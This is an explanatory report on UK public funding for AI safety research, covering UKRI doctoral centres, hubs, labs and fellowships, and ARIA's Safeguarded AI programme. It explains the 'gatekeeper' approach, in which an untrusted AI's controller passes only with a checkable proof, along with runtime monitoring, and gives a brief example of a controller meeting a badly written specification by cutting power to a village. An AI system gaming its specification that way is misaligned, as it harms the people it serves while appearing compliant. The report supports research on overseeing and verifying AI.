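A centre for doctoral training recruits a group of PhD students each year and teaches them together while they work on separate projects. UKRI selects new centres by competition and announced its last two rounds of AI centres more than four years apart, so a university that loses one competition can wait years for the next.

The older of the two centres with a strong safety focus, Safe and Trusted AI, dates from the first of those rounds. King's College London announced in 2019 that it would lead the centre with Imperial College London (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*). The centre offers a four-year PhD. Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 fully funded places for September 2022, and the centre has since welcomed its fifth cohort. If each cohort had about 12 students, it has recruited roughly 60. Industry partners have committed more than £1m.

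The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Its *Training the next generation of experts* says that engineers can verify such models and guarantee that solutions based on them are safe and correct. For example, if a warehouse robot has a written rule that it must not enter an aisle where someone is working, a program can check each planned route against the rule before the robot moves. A large language model contains no such rule to check, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. The centre's main method therefore suits robots and planning software better than frontier models.

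Students at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI research a range of topics. The centre lists a paper by Wenxi Wu on safe and efficient motion planning for robots. Another student, Matt MacDermott, co-wrote the best paper at TARK 2023, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

In 2023, King's applied for funding for a successor centre called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). UKRI (2023) shortlisted the bid along with 31 others, but it was not one of the 12 that won. King's now runs a doctoral programme with the same name. According to King's College London's *STaR-AI*, the programme builds on the earlier centre, and its projects range from new ways of certifying AI systems as safe to the effects of AI on work. The programme's full title begins with "King's Prize", which suggests that the university funds it.

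**York's centre**, SAINTS, won funding in 2023. It grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, which the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation had funded, according to the foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. In its bid, York planned to train 60 researchers. The team, led by Ibrahim Habli, includes specialists in law, philosophy and health as well as engineering.

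York focuses on "lifelong" assurance, which means showing that a system is still safe after it and its surroundings have changed. The bid used cancer screening as an example. An AI screening service may need updates as medical knowledge advances, and hospitals in different regions will use it differently. Evidence that the first version was safe may not apply to later ones. Staff may also start to trust the system more and check its results less, which can make it more dangerous even if the software has not changed. The same problem arises with frontier models, which companies update often, but York's bid concentrated on autonomous systems in settings where failures could injure people.

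Two more of the 12 centres have safety or trust in their titles. Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh train students to build dependable robots. A separate Edinburgh centre, which planned for more than 50 students, studies responsible and trustworthy language technology. It listed DeepMind, Meta and Google among its partners in its bid. Of the three centres, its work is the closest to current AI models, but it deals mainly with how people design and use them. The other nine centres' subjects include farming, digital healthcare and the environment, according to UKRI's announcement.

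The shortlist offers a rough check on whether UKRI's assessors were reluctant to fund this kind of work. Of the 32 shortlisted bids, six had "safe", "safety", "dependable", "trustworthy" or "responsible" in their titles, and three of those won. Nine of the other 26 won. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that safety bids did worse. The amount of safety research was limited because few universities proposed it, or because few such proposals survived the first stage.

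Future bids may depend more on outside money. Partners pledged £110m in cash or in kind to the 12 centres, or 94p for every £1 from UKRI. In its delivery plan for 2026-27, UKRI aims for at least £1.25 of partner investment per £1 it spends on doctoral places in priority areas. For an alignment centre, the obvious partners would be the AI companies whose models its students want to study. UKRI also announced up to £25m in the plan for a new doctoral competition, but for training focused on entrepreneurship.

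### The 2024 hubs and the 2026 laboratories

Each of the nine hubs brings together researchers from several universities to work on one subject. ResearchConnect's *UKRI Investing £100m in Transformative Innovations in AI Research* describes a hub at UCL that develops tools for building "responsible generative models". Newcastle leads a hub on edge AI, which runs on local devices rather than in data centres. Part of its work is protecting these systems from cyber threats, which is a form of AI security. A hub at Oxford uses geometry, topology and probability to improve AI methods in general. Safety researchers could work in any of these three hubs, but none has alignment as its stated purpose.

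The same package included £2m for Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme run by the Arts and Humanities Research Council. BRAID has placed fellows in government departments and regulators to work on subjects including AI regulation and safety. This is safety work of a kind, but it produces advice for officials and does not involve experiments on models.

In June 2026 UKRI announced two laboratories for fundamental AI research, with up to £60m from EPSRC. It had planned one, costing £40m. According to WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*, each will receive about £8m at first. The remaining £44m depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026, so only about £16m was firmly committed at launch.

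David Barber at UCL leads the first laboratory, SOFAIR, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. SOFAIR will develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Barber wants to move away from the few designs that most current systems rely on, partly because those systems still give inaccurate answers. Jakob Foerster at Oxford leads the second laboratory, BOLD, which will look for ways to train AI without vast, centralised computing power. He hopes the results will be more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs".

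That phrase is the closest either leader comes to mentioning alignment research. The main aims are cheaper AI and less dependence on foreign companies. Safety researchers may still benefit, because anyone can examine the inner workings of an open model, whereas universities usually can't examine those of a company's private model. Openness also creates a safety risk, because users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. Each laboratory has £2m for at least ten doctoral students, and how much safety research they do may depend on the topics their supervisors choose.

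### The Turing AI Fellows

On 16 November 2026 UKRI named 20 new Turing AI Fellows. Seventeen hold Pioneer fellowships and three hold Global fellowships, which are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain.

The rules make it unlikely that many of the 20 are safety specialists. UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)* restricts the Pioneer scheme to established researchers without a background in core AI who want to use AI on a problem in their own field, so someone who has spent ten years on alignment would not qualify. UKRI had planned up to 12 of these fellowships, according to the University of Bath's *Demand management in place for Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*, but awarded 17.

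Each Pioneer project can cost up to £2,187,500 over three years, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £1.75m. Even if all 17 Pioneer fellows received the maximum, their awards would total just under £30m. That leaves at least £9m for the three Global fellows, or about £3m each. A Global fellowship would therefore be a large award for an alignment researcher, but UKRI awarded only three, and only organisations with at least £25m of active AI research funding can host them.

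The projects UKRI highlighted in its announcement show that the word "safety" can easily mislead. Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's will use AI to improve neutrino measurements, which could help monitor nuclear reactors. This project applies AI to safety, and making the AI itself safe is secondary. Neil Cummins at the London School of Economics will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills.

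Jocelyn Monroe's project at Oxford is a borderline case. Monroe is a physicist and one of two Oxford academics in the group (Indaco, 2026, *Professor Monroe awarded Turing AI fellowship*). Her project uses the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events. Such a system has to be reliable on cases that hardly ever appear in its training data. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty when they look for a dangerous behaviour that a model shows once in a million conversations. Monroe's methods could be useful for assurance if they carry over, but her main subject is still physics.

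### UKRI's AI strategy and budget to 2030

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026 and calls AI its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. The budget tables list £1,584m for AI, including £1,133m for research on government priorities and £452m for companies. The table below compares these sums, in millions of pounds, with EPSRC's budget for applicant-led research, for which researchers choose their own subjects.

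| | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research on government priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
| AI support for companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| EPSRC applicant-led research, all subjects | 292 | 294 | 288 | 295 | 1,170 |

The first line nearly triples in four years, while EPSRC's applicant-led budget barely changes in cash terms, so inflation will reduce its value. From 2028-29, UKRI plans to spend more on directed AI research than EPSRC spends on applicant-led research in engineering, physics, chemistry, mathematics and computing combined. An alignment researcher would therefore gain more from a place in the AI programme than from any likely improvement in the open competitions.

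So far the programme has no separate budget for safety. UKRI's strategy names six priority areas but does not divide the money between them. One area is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI", in which UKRI promises to support technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias. By 2031 it wants regulated industries to be using AI systems with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability.

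These aims favour assurance. The word "alignment" appears once in the strategy, in a foreword by EPSRC's executive chair, Charlotte Deane, who includes it among issues that UKRI must "understand and take account of". UKRI is more definite about AI security, saying it will work with national security agencies to speed up the use of assured AI in intelligence, cyber defence and infrastructure protection.

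The first year's plans are narrower than the strategy. For 2026-27, UKRI's specific commitments under responsible AI are training for small and medium-sized companies, through BRAID, and studies and partnerships that would help Britain shape global standards. Neither is a grant competition for technical safety research. UKRI says one of its other AI calls funds projects that apply AI to problems in science and engineering. It is still working out later investments in its priority programmes, so a safety competition remains possible.

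### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute also depends on UKRI. It is an independent charity, but EPSRC pays its core grant, which supports the institute as a whole, including staff and programmes that no single project would cover. In 2024 the government promised £100m over five years for this grant. Ministers cannot simply order a charity to change its research, but they can make its managers worry about the next grant.

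In July 2025, Peter Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute calling for it to focus on defence and security, and warned that the government could review its longer-term funding the following year. That funding was about £20m a year, equivalent to a third of the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget.

The institute already had a base for this kind of work. In November 2024 the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes the institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". Research on how attackers could corrupt a model's training data fits the new priorities well, but a researcher studying whether a model might develop harmful aims without any attacker would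 have to make a more elaborate case for the work's relevance to national security.

### An unsolicited proposal on alignment

Researchers who do not fit any of these schemes can still send EPSRC a proposal on a subject of their choice. After peer review, a panel ranks it against competing proposals, and EPSRC funds the highest-ranked ones it can afford. Alignment proposals are eligible, but no money is reserved for them, and the reviewers may come from other parts of computer science and need persuading that the problem is real.

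According to UKRI's *Statistical Publication*, the success rate for applications assessed across UKRI fell from 27% in 2023-24 to 21% in 2024-25 and 19% in 2025-26. If each proposal had an independent 19% chance, a team that submitted three would have a 47% chance of winning at least one grant. These rates include Innovate UK's grants to companies, and the rate for AI proposals to EPSRC could be noticeably higher or lower.

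The success rate fell because UKRI made fewer than half as many awards as in 2023-24, while the number of applications assessed fell by only about a third over the two years. UKRI points out that spending is cyclical, with old programmes winding down before new ones begin, so some recovery is likely. The median award rose from £210,000 to £300,000 over the same period. An award of £300,000 might pay for one postdoctoral researcher for two or three years, enough for theoretical work or modest experiments.

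UKRI's favourite example of a successful applicant-led grant is EPSRC's funding for Oxford researchers to apply probability theory to robot navigation, without requiring a product. The researchers founded the driverless vehicle company Oxa in 2014, and it now employs more than 300 people. An alignment team could also seek an applicant-led grant by presenting its work as a problem in mathematics or machine learning. UKRI has promised guidance by January 2027 that will let assessors give more weight to novelty, which might also help such a team.

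## ARIA's Safeguarded AI awards for theory and tools

David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, chose one approach to AI safety, mathematical proof, and looked for people to work on it. EPSRC's open competition, by contrast, let applicants choose their topics. The £59m programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. British universities lead 13 of its 22 theory projects but only two of the six on law and society.

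### The gatekeeper

The original plan, set out by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the limits of testing. Evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model and count the dangerous answers, but a good result tells them little about the questions they did not ask. Experts who try to provoke bad behaviour cannot try everything either. Dalrymple wanted engineers to set a limit on the probability of serious harm and prove that a system stays within it under every plausible set of conditions. He called the process a "gatekeeper". It has four main steps:

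1. Experts write a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how they change. AI models help by extracting equations from papers and data, and people review each change.
2. Stakeholders agree a *safety specification*, which defines harm in the model's terms and limits its probability. In Dalrymple's sample specification, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
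3. An AI system produces a controller for the task and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the controller can go into use. If not, the AI tries again.

The fourth step relies on a *proof certificate*, which lets a simple program check an answer that was hard to find, much as a sudoku that took an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. Engineers therefore do not have to trust the AI that found the proof, even if it is far more capable than they are. Dalrymple wanted to keep the AI models that help write the world model at roughly human level, presumably so that people could follow their work.

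The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that rival AI developers might agree to use gatekeepers if the approach could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. ARIA has since said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

### A small electricity grid

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one use, and a toy version shows how the steps fit together. Suppose an island depends on wind turbines, a gas generator and a battery. In the world model, the battery gains or loses one unit of charge each minute, and the island has a blackout if the charge reaches zero. The specification requires the probability of a blackout ever happening to be below 1 in 10,000.

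An AI proposes a controller that runs the generator often enough to give the battery a 60% chance of gaining a unit each minute and a 40% chance of losing one, whatever happened before. The battery starts with 23 units. No simulation can show that this is enough, because no simulation runs for ever. So the AI also supplies a certificate, the formula V(x) = (2/3)^x, where x is the charge. V is a danger score, and the checker has to confirm two facts about it:

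- The score is 1 when the battery is empty, because (2/3)^0 = 1.
- The score does not rise on average. Starting from a charge of x, the expected score a minute later is 0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1), which works out as exactly (2/3)^x.

If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Here the starting value is (2/3)^23, or about 1 in 11,000, so the controller passes. Finding the formula took some ingenuity, but checking it takes two lines of arithmetic. A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, so its certificate would be far more complicated.

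### Twenty-two theory projects

Engineers describe different systems in different mathematical languages, such as differential equations for a generator and step-by-step rules for the software that runs it. Dalrymple wanted a common framework for combining such models, so that a model of an epidemic lockdown, for example, could change the demand in a model of the power grid. Technical area 1.1 (TA1.1) was to provide the theory. Its intended output, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for models, specifications and certificates, which anyone will be free to use.

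The call for proposals opened on 11 April 2024 and closed on 28 May. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists a first-year budget of up to £3.5m and an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA made 22. An equal split of the full budget would have given each project about £159,000 for the year, but the awards varied widely. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists £682,000 for Sam Staton's project, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's. These sums probably cover more than the first year, so Oxford's total of just over £1m can't be compared directly with the £3.5m. Staton's team had nine members. Yoshida's had five, so her award can have paid for only a small part of their time.

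In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed. The table shows the 13 that British universities lead, of which nine were active.

| University | Leader | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Sam Staton | Probability theory for world models | Active |
| Oxford | Alessandro Abate | Certifying AI agents | Active |
| Oxford | Nobuko Yoshida | Communication between autonomous components | Closed |
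| UCL | Fabio Zanasi | Diagrams for random processes | Closed |
| UCL, with Cornell | Alexandra Silva | Reasoning about randomised distributed systems | Closed |
| Edinburgh | Ohad Kammar | A core language for random processes | Closed |
| York | Radu Calinescu | Modelling and verifying uncertain systems | Active |
| Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | A logic for verified machine learning | Active |
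| Bristol | Alex Kavvos | Event structures as world models | Active |
| Birmingham | Mirco Giacobbe | Supermartingale certificates | Active |
| Sussex | Fernando Rosas | The right level of detail for world models | Active |
| Manchester | Nicola Gambino | Profunctors, a tool for studying formal theories | Active |
| Kent | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | Checking programs that use randomness | Active |

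ARIA does not say whether closed projects finished on schedule or ended early. Of the other nine projects, universities in Tallinn and Pisa lead three, independent researchers lead two, and non-university organisations lead four, of which three have closed.

Many of the teams use category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate to one another and combine. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, points out that circuits, networks and many kinds of model are all collections of objects connected under rules, so a general theory of such diagrams could cover them all. She compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases. But the relational model mattered because programmers built useful software on it, and a definition of modelling languages would be of little use to a grid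 operator if nobody implemented it.

ARIA let the teams depart from their original proposals. Dalrymple expected them to reconsider their problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. The Bristol project, for instance, began as a study of "two-dimensional Kripke semantics", a way of reasoning about changing states, and now has a different title. Researchers also work across projects. Giacobbe leads the Birmingham project, was on the team for another theory project and is working on one of the social and legal awards.

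### Certificates for systems that involve chance

The danger score for the island's battery is a simple *supermartingale certificate*. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. Giacobbe's project, with Diptarko Roy at Birmingham and Abate at Oxford, extends the method to requirements more complicated than "the battery never runs out". For example, a grid operator may also want a guarantee that if the grid's frequency keeps leaving its normal range, it also keeps coming back. Both requirements belong to a broad class that computer scientists call "omega-regular".

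The groundwork predates ARIA's awards. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) breaks each requirement down into pairs of conditions, A and B. A system satisfies a pair if A occurs only finitely many times or B occurs infinitely many times. In the frequency example, A occurs when the frequency is outside the normal range, and B occurs when it is inside.

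The certificate for each pair is a score that is never negative. When A occurs without B, the score must fall on average by at least a fixed amount. When B occurs, it may rise by a limited amount, and at all other times it must not rise on average. Because the score cannot go below zero and only B can raise it on average, it cannot keep falling forever unless B keeps occurring. So the frequency cannot keep leaving its range without also returning.

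This method proves that a system meets a requirement with probability 1, but most real systems can't achieve that. The next paper, *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), was partly funded by Safeguarded AI and handled lower probabilities by combining two certificates. One limits the chance that the system ever leaves a chosen set of states, as the battery's score limited the chance of a blackout. The other proves that the system is certain to meet the requirement if it stays within that set. If the chance of leaving is at most 5%, the system meets the requirement with a probability of at least 95%. The paper also proved that, for a wide class of requirements, there is always a set of states that brings the proven probability as close to the true one as desired.

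Abate and colleagues' main example is a gambler who starts with 10 units and, in each round, has a 51% chance of winning one unit and a 49% chance of losing one. The probability that the gambler eventually goes broke is about 67.03%. To prove a lower limit on this probability, they considered only fortunes below a ceiling. They could prove a limit of 62% with a ceiling of 50 units, and 67.02% with a ceiling of 200.

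Software that has to find the certificate itself performs worse. The team restricted it to polynomials, formulas made of powers of x. With powers up to x², it took 9 seconds to prove that the gambler's chance of going broke was at least 38%. With powers up to x⁵, it raised that lower bound to 62.1% but took 88 seconds. Computing time therefore rises quickly with precision, even when the model contains a single changing number.

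The paper describes its certificate as the first to give probability limits for omega-regular requirements. A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) made a similar claim for a different construction. Two such results so close together make it hard to argue that the advance depended on ARIA's money, although the money may have sped it up.

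ARIA also supported *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), who train a neural network to act as the danger score instead of choosing a type of formula in advance. They then use a separate method to prove that the network meets the conditions. If the score is at most 1 wherever the system can start and at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at least a 99% chance of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. One test case was a pendulum that a second neural network had to keep upright.

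Earlier neural certificates of this kind treated time as a series of separate steps, which can misrepresent a physical system. Neustroev and colleagues give the example of a quantity that halves at each step. Under the corresponding continuous-time equation, with a decay rate of one half, it shrinks by only about 39% per unit of time. A proof about the stepwise version may therefore not apply to a real machine.

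### Certifying a neural network

Abate's own project at Oxford, SAINT ("Safe AI ageNTs"), aims to certify AI agents when there is more than one plausible model of their surroundings and when the specification may change. It also aims to combine exact logical methods with statistical ones, which learn from samples and accept a small chance of error.

Two members of the team, Abate and Nikolaus Vertovec, have worked on one of the practical obstacles. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, studied certificates called *control barrier functions*. Such a function, B, is positive inside a region of safe states and zero at its edge. At every state in the region, the controller must have some available action u that satisfies

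max over u of (rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Well inside the region, B may fall. At the edge, where B is zero, the controller must be able to stop it falling any further. If the condition holds throughout the region, a system that starts there can stay there indefinitely.

Engineers can train a neural network to represent B, but they must then prove that the condition holds at infinitely many points. The usual logic-solving software becomes very slow as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the space of possible states into small cells. In each cell they calculate straight-line upper and lower limits for the network's output, for its slope and for the equations of the system. The slope is the hardest part because it is a product of terms from every layer of the network, and they have to replace each multiplication with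 simpler limits. If the condition holds even in the worst case these limits allow, it holds throughout the cell. If not, the software divides the cell and tries again.

This method cannot approve an invalid certificate, though it may fail to confirm a valid one. The paper's main contribution is to reduce the computation needed for an existing kind of proof, and its method handled larger networks than the leading logic-based methods could. The paper assumes a fixed safe region and a single known set of equations with no randomness, which are among the restrictions that SAINT was meant to remove.

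The networks in this research are also much smaller than language models, as Neustroev and colleagues say networks used in control systems generally are. These certificates therefore cannot yet show how a chatbot will behave. Dalrymple's plan partly allowed for this, since the gatekeeper would compress or otherwise adapt a large AI model into a network that was easier to verify, but none of these papers tests that step.

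### Software, interfaces and society

In the largest of the three calls, in February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m for software in two areas, TA1.2 and TA1.3. Teams in TA1.2 would build the system that stores models and checks proofs, and teams in TA1.3 would design ways for people to work with it. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency expected to fund three to six teams for 27 or 30 months and to decide after the first year whether to continue. Universities could apply, and ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, but it mainly wanted software development organisations. The budget was about four times the theory call's first-year budget, so most of the money for tools was in a competition that did not favour university departments. ARIA later added to the software budget, using £18m from a cancelled machine-learning award, and by May 2026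 it had allocated all its funding for theory and tools.

The plans for TA1.2 changed as AI agents improved. Ammann wants a database that many agents can use at once and that accepts a statement as a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. If two agents make incompatible changes to a model, the software should identify the rule they have broken. Ordinary version-control tools only show which lines of text differ.

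The third call, TA1.4, was for research on the social and legal side. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4m to two to six teams for projects of up to 18 months starting in March 2025, and planned a further £1m for later studies of the technology's effects on society. It chose six teams. ARIA's page on the winners does not give individual amounts, but an equal split would give each team about £567,000.

In an early version of the plan, ARIA expected to fund "multiple academic groups" for this work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* shows that British universities ended up leading only two of the projects. The other four leaders are the Institute for Law & AI, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Centre for Future Generations and the AI & Democracy Foundation.

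At Warwick, Markus Brill is studying how to combine different people's preferences about safety. On the island, a hospital might want the chance of a blackout kept below 1 in a million, while households might accept 1 in 1,000 in return for cheaper power. The specification can contain only one limit, and no one can work out from mathematics alone whose preference should count for more.

Pascal Berrang and Giacobbe at Birmingham are working with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany on verifying that an AI system is safe while keeping its details private. This could help a company prove to a regulator that its controller meets a specification without revealing how the controller works.

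### Can anyone write a good enough world model?

Every line of the proof for the island is correct, but the proof has a serious weakness. It assumes that the battery can always take another unit of charge, and real batteries fill up. If this one holds at most 23 units, a long enough run of bad minutes will eventually empty it. On average, the lights would go out after about 117 days.

This is the main objection to Safeguarded AI, and it applies to specifications too. If the specification counts only unplanned blackouts, a controller could meet it by deliberately cutting power to a village whenever the battery ran low. Dalrymple knew of the problem and designed the theory and tools work to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) also accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

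Part of the reply is that a model does not have to be exact. Engineers can make a proof more reliable by giving ranges instead of single values and requiring the proof to hold across them. If the island's engineers know only that the battery's chance of gaining a unit is between 55% and 65%, they can still meet the original specification, but they need to double the starting reserve from 23 units to 46. Ranges do not help with something that nobody thought to include in the model, such as the battery's capacity.

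Dalrymple proposed handling such omissions by monitoring the system while it runs. Software would compare incoming measurements with the model and, in some designs, switch to a simpler backup controller if it could no longer prove that the next action was safe. On the island, it would detect that the charge had stopped at 23 even though it could go higher in the model. This would warn engineers before the lights went out, provided someone was monitoring the right measurement and the backup was safe.

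Dalrymple also wanted to begin with problems that scientists already understand well, where engineers can take good measurements and compare new controllers with existing ones. That makes the reply fairly convincing for electricity grids. It is much weaker for a general-purpose AI assistant, because its harm can depend on how millions of people use its answers, and no accepted model of that exists. Ammann suggests that researchers may have to check even climate and epidemic models for consistency rather than correctness.

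Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. The interface teams are meant to make this checking easier by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The certificate research takes the equations describing each system as given, so it cannot settle whether that help will be enough.

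## ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award and its turn to cybersecurity

The theory and tools in Safeguarded AI were of little use without an AI system to work with them. ARIA planned to pay one non-profit £18m to build that system, but in autumn 2025 it cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. It then dropped the second phase of its trials in energy, healthcare and other industries. By late 2026 it had put £22m into a different use of mathematical proof, to show that software is secure.

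### An £18m award that no university could hold

The machine-learning work was technical area 2 (TA2), a label that ARIA reused in 2026 for cybersecurity. The winner would have fine-tuned copies of an existing frontier model, training them further for particular jobs. Some copies would have helped experts write world models and reason from them. Others would have searched for safety proofs and trained controllers.

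In April 2025 Dalrymple warned that people could misuse these abilities if the work succeeded. The winner therefore had to be a British non-profit with a board that put the public interest first, and with security strong enough to stop anyone stealing its models. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet those standards. A university could still help set up a separate non-profit, like the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London.

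In the competition's first phase, ARIA offered a total of £1m to up to five teams. Each would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff and spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The second phase opened to everyone on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. ARIA asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages, mostly about how the organisation would run. It also asked for evidence that other funders would add at least £3.6m if the bid won. ARIA had said from the start that it might not fund anyone.

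In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained how the award ended. Close to the October deadline, he told two colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every applicant. The chief technology officer suggested cancelling the award immediately, and the chief executive agreed when they called him.

Dalrymple's reason was that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his forecasts, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, also indicated faster progress. He now expected commercial models to acquire many of the abilities ARIA wanted without its help. A team that spent 2026 and 2027 fine-tuning its own models might have ended up with something worse than the commercial models available to any company.

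That is a good argument against the technical half of the award, but the other half was an attempt to design an institution the public could trust with dangerous AI. If commercial models do the work instead, AI companies decide who may use them, and ARIA's revised plan has no equivalent of the non-profit and its board.

The cancellation also left open who would maintain the programme's software. ARIA had intended the new organisation to take this over in late summer 2027. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann lists maintenance among the programme's unresolved questions. This matters to the university teams whose theory is meant to go into the software, because people will not keep using a modelling language that nobody maintains.

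### Nine trials without a second phase

ARIA also wanted to show, through work it called TA3, that guaranteed-safe AI would be worth paying for. In August 2024 Dalrymple offered £5.4m for about ten teams to spend until the end of March 2026 exploring possible uses, from railway signals to clinical trials. The teams would find out what customers needed, gather data and write test problems of increasing difficulty. ARIA planned to spend about £8.4m on a second phase, in which two to four teams would work full-time on a product.

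ARIA chose nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. An equal split of the funding would have given each team £600,000.

**SAGEflex**, led by Thomas Morstyn with Jakob Foerster, was about the electricity grid. Electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries could help balance supply and demand by changing when they use power, but there will be millions of them, too many for a traditional central control system. The alternative is to let each device learn by trial and error to make its own decisions while co-operating with the others. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it has no safety guarantees. Morstyn's team set out to develop safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions.

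Oxford's other project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, dealt with AI that automates business processes, such as handling insurance claims. The team planned to describe each process as a series of steps with probabilities, then analyse it with PRISM, an established verification tool. An insurer might use this to calculate the chance that its system pays a claim without making a required check.

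Early in 2026 ARIA decided not to hold the second phase. The nine projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. One possible example is HASH, a start-up whose team had interviewed more than 80 people about the supply of medicines. In April ARIA raised a contract with HASH from £0.8m to £6.5m, according to its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026). The increase is larger than the budget for all the original trials. The list does not name the programme, so some or all of the money may be for software tools.

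The second phase would have funded at most four teams and was open to newcomers, so at least five of the nine would have had to stop anyway. However, ARIA had promised in 2024 that the programme's AI systems would be tailored to the teams' test problems. Once it cancelled the machine-learning award, nobody was building those systems. The SAGEflex team therefore lost the expected user of its test problems, though others who work on power grids may still find them useful.

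### What ARIA thought it had got wrong

ARIA gave a different reason for ending the trials. The gatekeeper plan assumed that the most powerful AI might stay locked away, with only its checked products reaching the outside world. The trials were meant to show that this was a much safer way to release AI than a chat service open to everyone. According to ARIA, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ("Dual-use" AI can do serious harm as well as good.)

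If anyone can use a powerful model directly, an attacker can use it to break into the grid's computers, and a certified controller for the grid would not stop them. ARIA concluded that it should help defenders first. This is a reasonable case for urgency, but it does not make certified controllers less useful. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and she has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Since the programme ends that December, any work on physical systems would have to be short.

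The choice of cybersecurity reversed an earlier decision. In 2024 Dalrymple had excluded verified software from the trials, reasoning that AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission was to change people's minds about what was possible. By November 2025 his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections such as those between parts of a water system.

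Dalrymple pointed to HACMS, an American defence research programme that had used formal verification to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive, had led HACMS. Soon afterwards Dalrymple became technical adviser to the ARIA programme, and Ammann, who had helped to run it since before its launch, took over as director.

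Software also avoids much of the world-model problem. Engineers certifying a program mainly have to describe the program and the messages that can reach it, while those certifying a grid controller have to describe the weather, the machines and the people who use the power. ARIA gave applicants several example targets, including SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Because an attacker can send SSH any bytes, a team would have to prove that no sequence of bytes lets someone in without authorisation or makes the program behave in a way its designers did not define.

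Such a proof would not help if an administrator gave away a password. ARIA limits its aim to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

### Eight weeks to build, attack and start again

The cybersecurity call opened on 20 May 2026 with £20m. ARIA wanted three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, each receiving about £2.5m to £3.5m. One independent "red team" would receive £2m to £3m to attack what they built. Work would begin on 1 September and finish by the end of November 2027.

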